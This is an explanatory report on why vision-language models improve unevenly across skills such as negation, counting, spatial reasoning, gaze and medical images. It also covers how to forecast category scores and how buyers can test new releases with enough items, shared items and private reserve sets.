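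The hand check also helps to explain an odd result in UniBench. Contrastive models were poor at recognising handwritten digits, although a very simple neural network reaches 99% on the same task. Millions of the models' training captions contained digits, which Al-Tahan and colleagues took as evidence against a shortage of data. But in LAION-2B, only about a fifth of the captions with a counting keyword described a number of visible things. A digit in a caption may be part of a date or a price, which teaches the model nothing about the picture.

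Kamath and colleagues next tested whether larger models overcome the shortage. They compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open generative VLM.

| Skill | Chance | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 25.0% | 37.6% | 61.7% |
| Counting | 11.1% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Negation | 25.0% | 33.4% | 28.4% |
| Before or after an event | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

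Only spatial reasoning improved clearly. Among 32 contrastive models trained with different amounts of computing power, those trained with more were better at counting, barely better at negation, and no better at spatial relations or time. The contrastive models scored well below chance on negation because they tended to ignore the word "not" and match the rest of the caption.

How often a skill appears in captions doesn't fully predict how well a model does at it. LLaVA's training data had more counting than spatial language, yet only spatial reasoning improved with size. Molmo's data had about half as much spatial language as LLaVA's, yet Molmo scored 76–88% on spatial relations. One likely reason is that Molmo also learned from data that give objects' coordinates, which a keyword search doesn't count.

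Two Qwen models of about the same size show how much training can matter. The score on spatial relations rose from 47.1% for Qwen-VL 7B to 98.3% for its successor, Qwen2-VL 7B. Negation rose from 24.2% to 56.1% and time from 67.5% to 84.0%, while counting stayed at about 85%. Something other than size must have caused most of this improvement, but the comparison can't separate the effects of new data, new training methods and a better encoder.

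People will supply the missing information if asked. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% mentioned time. These shares rose to 52% and 44% when the instructions asked for both. Asking for one kind of information didn't lead annotators to add the others.

The researchers couldn't afford to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they further trained LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, 7% of which involved counting. This supports the missing-data explanation, but the difference was under four points on a test of about 500 pictures, and people scored 100%. The evidence is better for negation,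 since captions contain very little negation and size didn't help, though the study didn't test training a model on more of it.

### What the encoder passes on

Researchers can check whether an encoder has kept a detail by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output. If the probe can recover the detail but the model's answer doesn't reflect it, the problem is later in the model.

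*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 83 cases in which altering a picture had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL's answer. For each of six VLMs, the researchers trained a probe to tell the altered pictures from the originals. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, and the share of answers that changed was 66 to 71 percentage points lower. The size of this gap is misleading because a probe that guessed would score about 50%, while a model that ignored the picture would change 0% of its answers. Detecting that a picture has changed is also easier than extracting the right answer from it. Still, the probes' accuracy shows that some information about the change got through the encoder.

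*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) similarly reports that visual information was present inside models even when they gave the answer that language alone would suggest. This could be why models give a familiar logo its usual number of stripes. However, adjusting the models' internal signals improved their use of the image by only 3.8% at most. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) traces visual information through the language model's layers. On tasks that involve outlining objects, this information built up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply.

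*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding that the difficulty in counting lies in turning the visual information into a number word. It also warns that a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with its accuracy on a control task, since a probe can learn to do part of the task itself.

These results weaken the encoding explanation but don't rule it out. A probe can show that the encoder kept some information, but not that it kept every detail a hard question needs. Image size affects BabyVision scores, which suggests that models do sometimes miss such details.

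### Training on the task itself

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, which found little relation between release date and accuracy, also included a training experiment. The researchers combined their two sets of photographs, used 70% of the 2,260 images to train GazeLLE, the specialised gaze model, and kept 20% for the final test. GazeLLE's accuracy rose from 15.65% to 34.15% when the head and eyes pointed at different objects, and from 65.2% to 76.8% with natural poses.

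When the head and eyes agreed, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 70.0%, so the model hadn't just learned to avoid the object that the head faced. GazeLLE's usual setup leaves its image encoder unchanged, which suggests that the encoder already passed on some information about the eyes. The errors therefore seem more likely to come from a lack of suitable training examples than from weak encoding.

GazeLLE isn't a VLM, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would work for GPT-5.2 or its successors. The researchers split the photographs at random, so the test set showed the same three people as the training set. They didn't test the model on new people or in new surroundings. Its accuracy reached 98% on the training photographs, far above its test scores, which suggests that it memorised many of those photographs.

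A June 2026 study went further in testing transfer. Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained an open model called BAGEL on three spatial tasks set in simulated rooms:

- Perspective taking: say whether an object would be on the left or right, or closer or further away, after a move to a marked spot.
- Path tracing: from a map with a route drawn on it, say what someone would see to one side halfway along.
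- Counting across views: say how many chairs, for example, are in a room shown in several overlapping pictures.

They trained a separate version of the model for each task, on 11,000 to 21,000 examples. The simplest form of training used only the pictures, the question and the correct answer, with no explanation. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after this training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
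|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | Same simulator | 40.3% | 97.5% |
| | A different simulator, Habitat | 62.7% | 82.0% |
| | SAT, another test of perspective | 34.9% | 59.1% |
| Path tracing | Same simulator | 29.9% | 65.7% |
| | Maps of real buildings | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Counting across views | Same simulator | 35.4% | 63.9% |
| | Real photographs from MessyTable | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| | Real rooms from ScanNet | 40.5% | 52.0% |
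| | MindCube, a test of spatial layout | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| | All-Angles, matching scenes across views | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The 57-point gain in perspective taking overstates what the model learned, because BAGEL began below the test's chance level of about 50%. Some of the training must have corrected a tendency towards wrong answers. The final score of 97.5% is still a large improvement over chance.

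Scores rose on every other test too, though by less. In perspective taking, the gain was 57 points in the original simulator and 19 in Habitat. The small gain on MessyTable could be chance, since that test has only 200 questions. On the maps of real buildings, the trained model still scored far below Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 83.2% without special training.

This transfer is broader than in Gazak and colleagues' experiment, where training on square grids of points didn't help with circular ones. It supports the view that models are weak in some spatial categories because they have had too little training on them. The training may also have improved the image encoder, so this experiment doesn't show whether the encoder was part of the problem.

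Bigverdi and colleagues also trained BAGEL to draw the missing view before answering. This helped with counting across views, where accuracy reached 67.3%, but the drawings for path tracing were often poor. When the researchers supplied the correct view instead, accuracy on one version of path tracing rose from 50.4% to 86.7%. The model's main difficulty was therefore working out what the unseen view would look like.

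### Reasoning in words

BAGEL did worse at these spatial tasks when it was trained to describe the scene in words before answering than when it was trained on answers alone. It scored 83.1% rather than 97.5% in perspective taking, and 49.7% rather than 65.7% in path tracing. Bigverdi and colleagues suggest that changes of viewpoint are hard to put into words, so the descriptions add errors.

Li and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The two kinds did not differ significantly on 10 of the 12 abilities tested, and the reasoning models were worse at taking another person's viewpoint. Giving models a short description of the concept behind the question raised accuracy by more than six points and helped more than asking them to think step by step. The models therefore had some relevant knowledge that they didn't normally apply.

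Most of those models are now old, and reasoning may help current ones more. The spatial study offers a hint of this. GPT-5 scored 79.8% in perspective taking, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 45.5%. Different reasoning settings could be the cause, although the study didn't test for this.

### Tools for inspecting images

Many current models can run code to enlarge, crop or measure a picture. If they do poorly because small details get lost, these tools should help.

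The best evidence on recent models comes from *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 161 questions about laboratory images such as gels, cell counts and DNA maps. The models received only the image and the question. In August, the two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 26.5%, and they got fewer than 17% of the questions right on all three attempts. Depending on the model, 83–93% of errors came from misreading the image, most often through miscounting or mismeasuring. Wrong scientific principles accounted for at most 6.4% of errors.

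Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models that could run code and inspect the images. It counted a question as solved only if a model got it right in all three attempts. By that standard, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, compared with less than 17% in August.

The tools and the models changed together, so the rise can't be credited to the tools alone. GPT-6.1 Sol also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which suggests that the newer models would have done better even without the tools. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on VIALS without tools, or GPT-5.6 Sol with them, would help separate the two effects.

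More inspection didn't reliably bring better results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. One question asked for the approximate weight of a protein, shown by a faint spot on a gel. The three models below took very different routes:

- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once, looked at it and gave the right answer in six turns.
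- Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the position of the spot against the scale and reached the same answer in 18 turns.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but gave the wrong range. It seems to have measured from the printed label instead of the spot.

Tools can magnify a detail, but the model still has to recognise which detail matters. Scale Labs tested 2025 models on VisualToolBench, a set of problems that call for image tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than o3 despite making fewer tool calls (10,212 against 16,116), and errors of perception caused 70–82% of all failures. Tools brought only modest gains on the visual puzzles in *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026).

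Tools can lower a model's score. When Santelmo and colleagues let models run code on their text-only questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points but GPT-5.4 lost five. Some models wrote correct code but made mistakes when copying the question into it.

### Which explanation fits which category

No single explanation covers every weak category. For each one, the table gives the explanation that the experiments best support and the main reason to doubt it.

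| Category | Best-supported explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Missing data | Nobody in these studies trained a model on many more negations |
| Viewpoint and layout | Too little training on the task | Gains shrink outside the training simulator |
| Gaze | Too few examples where head and eyes disagree | The training experiment used a specialised model and the same three people |
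| Counting | Partly missing data, partly trouble turning what the model sees into a number | Extra counting examples helped only slightly |
| Laboratory images | Undecided between weak encoding and too little training | Tools and better models arrived together |

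## What uneven progress means for forecasting

There are three main ways to forecast a VLM's score on one type of task.

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the category's own trend | Scores will keep changing at the same rate | Training on the task causes a jump, or scores near the floor or ceiling |
| Predict the score from a general index | One overall ability largely determines the score | The category doesn't follow overall ability |
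| Predict the score from related categories | Categories that rose and fell together will continue to do so | Training helps only one of them, or the new model is unlike older ones |

The methods also need different data. Extending a trend requires several models' scores on the same items. An index can help when few models have been scored on a test, because it also uses their scores on other tests. The third method needs some of the new model's scores, so it can fill gaps in an existing model's results. To use it to predict how well a model will count in 2028, a forecaster would first have to forecast that model's scores in the related categories.

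### An average, a flat category and a jump

Suppose a test has ten equally weighted categories, and the average score is 70% and rising by 8 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in two and a half years. Suppose also that one category stays flat at 30%, so the other nine average 74.4% and gain 8.9 points a year. When the overall average reaches 90%, those nine will average 96.7% and the flat category will still be at 30%.

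The average can reach 90% only because the flat category has a small weight. If the test had five categories instead of ten, the average could not exceed 86%, even with perfect scores in the other four.

Extending the flat category's own trend gives a forecast of 30%, which is right for as long as the category stays flat. A forecaster who looked only at the average might expect the category to gain 20 points as well and reach 50%, or 62% if they added the average's gain in log-odds.

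Now suppose developers start training models on this type of task, and a model released after two years scores 75%. If the score is still 75% six months later, the own-trend forecast of 30% is 45 points too low. The forecasts based on the average are closer, but only by luck, since they were too high for every release before the jump.

Updating the trend doesn't solve the problem. If five models released six months apart scored 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 75%, a straight line fitted to those scores would rise by 18 points a year. It would predict 66% for the next release, lower than the latest score, and would pass 100% less than two and a half years after the jump.

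It would be better to forecast the outcomes with and without a jump separately, because the expected score alone would be misleading. If the chance of a jump is 20% a year, the chance of one within two and a half years is about 43%. The expected score is then 49%, but the actual score will probably be near 30% without a jump or 75% with one. Past scores in a flat category are little help in estimating the chance of a jump, but training experiments are more useful. For example, BAGEL's large gain on perspective questions showed that its low score there was not a lasting limit.

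### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-known general index, uses Ho and colleagues' formula to give each model a capability value and each test a difficulty and a slope. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a range of plausible values for each of these. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale.

The slope greatly affects a forecast. Two tests in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

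The index allows tests to improve at different rates, but every slope has to be positive. A category with no improvement can therefore appear only as one with a very shallow slope, and its forecast will still rise as models become more capable.

A forecaster can predict a test score by extending the trend in the best models' capability and putting the result into the formula. Ho and colleagues suggest this especially for tests that few models have taken. If a test depends on abilities that the single capability number doesn't capture, they say extending the test's own trend may be better. They also think the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts for a new visual test could therefore be too low.

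Very little of the index's data is visual. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with results for 264 models. Judging by what they cover, only about five (8%) clearly involve vision:

- VPCT, on simple physics in pictures
- GeoBench, on working out where a picture was taken
- OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, on operating a computer
- ScienceQA, which has some questions with images

A few other tests may contain some images. The list doesn't include MMMU or any video test, although Ho and colleagues' original set included one, VideoMME. A forecast of counting or chart reading based on this index would therefore rely mostly on results in mathematics, coding and text.

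Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields, but it describes only those for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so a visual version made the same way couldn't show whether vision was improving more slowly than other abilities. That version could show only that some models are better or worse at visual tasks than their general scores suggest.

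Such differences can last for years or fade. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models did better at software than their general scores predicted. They did worse than predicted at mathematics, but by less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### METR's time horizons across domains

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives another way to compare progress between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using this relationship:

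log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes people, and β is how much harder tasks get for models as the tasks get longer. When β is 0.6, its average on METR's own software tasks, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allowed for guessing.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
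|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | – |

Similar growth rates don't close the gap between two domains. If the time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than for software and both double every four months, that ratio stays the same. But 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so computer use reaches any given horizon about two years after software does, which matches METR's estimate of the delay. Whether this counts as lasting unevenness depends on whether the forecaster cares about the ratio or the delay.

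The result for computer use is uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed β was the same as for software. OSWorld's tasks are also short. According to Epoch AI, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. A one-hour horizon would be far outside the range OSWorld can measure.

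The gap isn't necessarily about vision either. OSWorld reports that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which developers may be able to fix quickly. But models were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

Video length was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% at more than 1,000 minutes, but this wouldn't mean that it could do 1,000 minutes of human work, because a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part. METR also tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions labeled with the parts of each video that matter, and the length of those parts had little or no effect on accuracy. For video, a percentage score is more informative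 than a time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, includes newer measurements for software but still relies on the 2025 results for other domains. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even for software, it now treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because its test tasks are too short.

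### How accurate predictions have been

The best evidence on predicting VLM performance comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, they tested 108 VLMs on 176 datasets, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. For accuracy scores, the typical error (root mean square) was 7.3 points with 20% of the scores hidden and 15.9 points with 90% hidden.

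New models were much harder to predict than new datasets. When Zhao and colleagues added seven newer models and revealed 20% of their scores, the basic method had a larger error (0.326) than a simple combination of averages (0.303). An improved version, which also used information such as a model's size and image encoder, did slightly better than the averages (0.297). With half of the scores revealed, its error fell to 0.228. These errors combine accuracy with a measure of text similarity, so they aren't percentage points. The researchers suggest that new models are hard to predict because they often have new designs and large improvements, which forecasters need to anticipate.

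Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a similar system, BenchPress, for 84 leading models and 133 benchmarks, most of them not visual. In log-odds, and after putting the benchmarks on a common scale, its prediction is:

predicted score = overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two u values describe a model's particular strengths, and the two v values describe how much those strengths count toward a benchmark score. Unlike a single index, BenchPress can therefore give two equally strong models different profiles. When half of each model's scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

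In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only older models' scores and a few of each model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures are too low because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the reported median is the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

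In BenchPress, predictions got worse without benchmarks whose scores closely tracked the target's, but removing all the benchmarks with the same category label made no detectable difference. Tests that have tracked counting scores in the past would therefore be better for predicting a counting score than tests labeled "perception". Predictions were also less accurate when models' scores on the target benchmark varied widely, and when the older models in the data were out of date.

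These median errors pool many kinds of task, so they could hide large errors in a few visual categories. A forecaster could check this for BenchPress, because Microsoft's public score table marks which benchmarks take images as input.

Guo and colleagues' results on Humanity's Sixth Sense allow a small check of forecasts by task type. Suppose a forecaster knew how much the overall score rose between two releases and assumed that every task type gained the same amount. The table shows how far off the forecaster would have been, in percentage points, averaged over the GPT Sol, Claude Opus, Gemini Flash and Muse Spark lines.

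| Task type | Average actual gain | Average error | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 14.3 | 2.2 | Mixed |
| Physical and spatial | 14.4 | 2.4 | Mixed |
| Social | 10.6 | 4.3 | Too high in all four lines |
| Abstract | 21.1 | 6.2 | Too low in all four lines |

The overall gain predicted gains on time and spatial tasks well. It consistently overestimated gains on social tasks and underestimated gains on abstract ones, although four lines are too few to be sure of a pattern. A real forecast would be harder, because here the overall gain was already known and included each task type.

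Extending a category's own trend can give a much less accurate forecast than assuming the category will change as much as the overall score. On social tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Sol scored 22.4%. Another drop of the same size would have put GPT-6.1 Sol at 17.5%, but it scored 36.4%. Adding the rise in the overall score to GPT-6 Sol's result would have given 37.8%. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, but forecasters often have little more data for a new test.

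Forecasts of general ability can also miss a change in how developers train models. Ho and colleagues calculated that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose the date for that reason and attribute the underestimate to reasoning models. A small error in the general forecast could still mean a large error on a particular test, especially a test with a steep slope.

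### Whether the unevenness will last

One view is that unevenness is temporary because developers train away any weakness that someone measures. In support of this, METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to use for training. Models have already improved at several visual tasks they were weak at, including reading clocks and following contours, whether through such training or for other reasons. METR also found no domain in which progress had clearly slowed, even where models were far behind.

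The opposing view is that unevenness persists because new weaknesses keep appearing. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggle to learn from experience in EBR-bench, a new test that uses a complex board game. EBR-bench doesn't test vision, but Humanity's Sixth Sense and other recent visual tests also found large gaps between models and people. Training may also raise scores on a test without improving the underlying skill. For example, small models learned to compare points on a square grid but got no better with a circular one.

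These views are partly compatible. Each known weakness could disappear within a few years while researchers keep finding others. In that case, a forecaster should expect low-scoring categories to improve but shouldn't expect models to become good at everything. The existing evidence is also biased in both directions. Researchers design new tests to expose weaknesses, which makes unevenness look permanent. METR points out that researchers may also choose domains where progress is likely soon, which makes weaknesses look easy to fix. METR had too few domains with short time horizons to tell whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

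To find out which view is closer to the truth, researchers would need to choose tasks without regard to how well models do on them. They could draw a new random sample each year from the things people ask VLMs to do, and measure the share of tasks on which people still beat the best model by a wide margin. If that share fell from 30% to 20% to 10%, unevenness would be fading. If it stayed at 30% while scores on the older samples rose, developers would be fixing known weaknesses without making the models more even.

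A second, private test of each skill would also help. If scores rose much faster on the public test than on the private one, developers would have trained models to do better on the public test without fixing the underlying weakness. Recording how long each published weakness took to disappear, and which ones never did, would let forecasters estimate the yearly chance that scores in a flat category jump. The worked example used an invented figure for that chance.

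## What uneven progress means for testing and choosing models

Suppose a company wants a model to check photographs of deliveries. The model has to read the label (which it gets right 95% of the time), identify the product (95%) and count the boxes (50%). If the steps succeed independently, the whole job succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 45% of the time. A new release that raises the first two steps to 99% but leaves counting at 50% brings this only to 49%.

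That release would raise the average score for the three steps from 80% to 82.7%. Another release might produce the same average by raising only counting, from 50% to 58%, and the job would then succeed 52% of the time. Using a separate tool for counting that is right 80% of the time would raise success to 72%. Real steps aren't fully independent, since one blurred photograph can spoil all three, but the job can't succeed more often than its weakest step.

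A buyer therefore needs a score for each step, and the leading models now score almost the same on the best-known averages. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Narrower tests can still show a difference. In a table from Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0% on the chart-reading test Chartography, but 58.6% and 49.7% on Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests drawing floor plans from photographs.

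### How many items a category needs

Category scores are useful only if each category has enough tasks. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* reports that the model passed 50 of 67 tasks. It passed all 14 on understanding objects, 15 of 19 on spatial understanding, 11 of 15 on finding defects, 7 of 9 on documents and 3 of 10 on counting. Counting had the lowest pass rate, but with only 10 tasks, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

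The standard error of a score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. With 50 items and 50% accuracy, this is 7 points. If an older and a newer model each take their own 50 items, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 points, so a 10-point gain can't be told from noise. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points for one score and 2.2 for the difference.

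Giving both models the same items narrows the uncertainty at no extra cost. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this for nearly all comparisons. The reason is in the formula for the variance of the difference between models A and B:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. This makes the covariance positive, and subtracting it leaves a smaller variance.

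For right-or-wrong answers, only the items on which the models disagree matter. Suppose the old model gets 25 of 50 items right and the new one gets 30. The new model fixes seven of the old one's mistakes and makes two new ones. The standard error of the gain is then

√((d − g²) / n) = √((0.18 − 0.01) / 50) = 5.8 points

where d is the share of items on which only one model is right and g is the gain. That is much better than 10 points, but the 95% interval still runs from about −1 to 21.

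*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating how many items a test needs before building or buying it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level. For a gain from 50% to 60%, that takes about 385 items per model if the models answer different items, but about 135 if they answer the same items and disagree on 18% of them. For a five-point gain, the figures are about 1,560 and 560. A reasonable target for most buyers is a few hundred items per category, given to every model.

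Even these numbers hold only if the items are independent. Four questions about the same X-ray provide less information than one question about each of four X-rays, so the tester should count images or patients when calculating the interval. Models also give different answers from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. A true standard error of 7 points would appear as 3 or 4, and many chance differences would look like real changes.

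### Medical images

Medicine is a good field for checking whether newer models improve on every type of image, because hospitals use many types and a model may have been trained on far more of some than others. The clearest comparison is in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training*, which tested two old models, GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, on the same 104 illustrated questions from Japan's surgical board examination, with and without the images.

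| Image type | Questions | GPT-4, with images | GPT-4o, with images | GPT-4, without | GPT-4o, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 60 | 42% | 65% | 45% | 62% |
| Ultrasound | 13 | 46% | 92% | 62% | 77% |
| Plain X-ray | 10 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Fluoroscopy (moving X-ray) | 10 | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| MRI | 8 | 63% | 63% | 25% | 50% |
| All illustrated questions | 104 | 45% | 67% | 44% | 62% |

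The MRI score appears unchanged, but with only eight questions, one more correct answer would have raised it by 12.5 points. That is too few questions to tell whether performance on MRI changed. Only the CT gain is based on a fair number of questions, and it is too large to be explained by chance.

GPT-4o answered 23 more questions correctly than GPT-4 when both had the images, and 18 more when neither did. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better medical knowledge and reasoning about the text. A hospital choosing a model to read scans could easily have mistaken this improvement for better vision.

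Newer models show the same problem. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* tested three models from late 2025. All three beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro when they had only the text of the questions, but the images helped them to very different degrees:

- Gemini 3 Pro built on the ability to use images that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already shown.
- Claude benefited significantly from the images for the first time in this series of studies, though only modestly.
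- GPT-5.1 still showed no significant benefit. This doesn't prove that the images were no use to it, but its better text score is no evidence that it reads scans better than its predecessors.

The same research group had earlier recorded 45% for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, from November 2023, and 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. Those totals rose quickly, but they combine results that the tests with and without images separate. *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance* reports a similar gap on a 106-question American radiology exam. ChatGPT's total rose from 58.5% with GPT-4 to 69.8% with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 88.1% on the written questions and only 57.8% on those with images.

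*LMOD+* (2025), which tested 24 models on eye images, reports a decline in recognising anatomy. In the InternVL family of open models, version 1.5 did better than the newer 2.0 and 2.5 on cross-sections of the retina, laser scans and colour photographs of the back of the eye. Version 2.5 improved notably on photographs of the lens. The researchers attribute this to extra training images of related diseases, which fits the training experiments described earlier. But scores varied a lot even among models of the same family and size, so the decline may reflect which versions the researchers compared rather than a loss of skill between generations.

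Scores from one question set can't replace results missing from another. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a set of 50 hard cases, GPT-5 scored 22% on CT, 31% on X-rays and 45% on MRI. Radiologists scored 89% on the X-rays. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 scored 81.7% on CT, but the questions in that set were probably much easier.

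In these studies, newer models usually score higher on medical questions, but the gains differ by image type, and part of the gain has nothing to do with images. There is only weak evidence that scores have fallen, or that they have stayed flat on any type of medical image. The newest models in these studies are about a year old. In Rasheed and colleagues' September results, GPT-6 Astra barely beat its rivals on microscope images, which suggests that at least one specialised type is still hard.

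### Testing a new release

A company or hospital can get better evidence for its own work than any of these studies provide. The following procedure avoids most of the problems that distort trends in scores by release date, such as changed settings and leaked questions.

1. **Split the job into steps.** Give each step its own category, and set a minimum score for every category in which failure would be costly. Decide at this stage how large a decline would matter.
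2. **Collect items from real work.** Sample them at random, without looking at what any model gets right, and have two people agree on each answer.
3. **Lock half of them away.** Assign the items to a working set and a reserve set at random, and show the reserve set to no model.
4. **Run the new release and the older models together.** Use the same images, prompts, reasoning settings, tools and grading for all of them.
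5. **Calculate the change in each category, with an interval.** Once there are several releases, fit a slope to each category.
6. **Apply the minimum scores.** Reject the release for any step where it falls short, whatever its average.
7. **Check large gains on the reserve set.** Then write a new reserve set for the next release.

Buyers are most tempted to skip Step 4, because developers have already published scores for the older models. Those scores depend on who ran the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a score of 42.6% on Chartography without tools. Anthropic's later page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8%, and Google DeepMind's table lists it at 46.2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 3.6 points, more than half of the six-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

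Test settings can affect a score more than the model version does. Fable 5.1's Chartography score doubled to 86.2% when the model had tools for cropping and analysing the image. Settings can also determine whether a newer model appears better or worse than the previous one. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks with professional documents, the score rose from 82.7% for Fable 5 to 85.4% for Fable 5.1 without tools, but fell from 87.1% to 85.1% with them. Both changes are small enough to be noise, and a buyer who saw only one of them might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

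A setting may also help with only some categories. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) found that letting models reason before writing a caption helped with CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI, but not with rarer types such as angiograms. Turning reasoning on only for the new release would therefore distort the comparison between image types.

Older models eventually become unavailable. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* used a different version of GPT-4 Turbo than the group's previous study because the developer had withdrawn the original. It is worth running the old model on new items while it is still available, and saving every answer so that testers can apply any later change in grading to all models.

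Two extra runs are useful and take little effort. One gives the models the questions without the images, to show whether higher scores come from better vision or better guessing, as in the surgical exam. The other tests the same model twice, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends. If the two runs of the same model seem to differ significantly in many categories, the intervals are too narrow.

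The minimum score should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval rather than to the score itself. If a hospital requires 80% and a model scores 86% on 200 items, the lower limit (one-sided, at the 95% level) is about 81%, so the model passes. If the model gets the same score on 50 items, the lower limit is about 76%, and the hospital needs more items before it can decide.

The reserve set guards against training aimed at the test. Working items may not stay private once a hosted model has processed them. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Storing data doesn't mean training on it, but the buyer has to rely on the developer's policy. A much larger gain on the working set than on the reserve set is a warning sign of such training, but with 200 items in each set, chance alone can produce a gap of about eight points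 between the two gains.

### Cost and false alarms

The computing for these tests is fairly cheap, even for an ordinary buyer. Suppose a test has three critical categories of 200 items each, and each answer uses 2,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, one run costs about $80. Running four models three times each would cost about $1,000 at the same prices.

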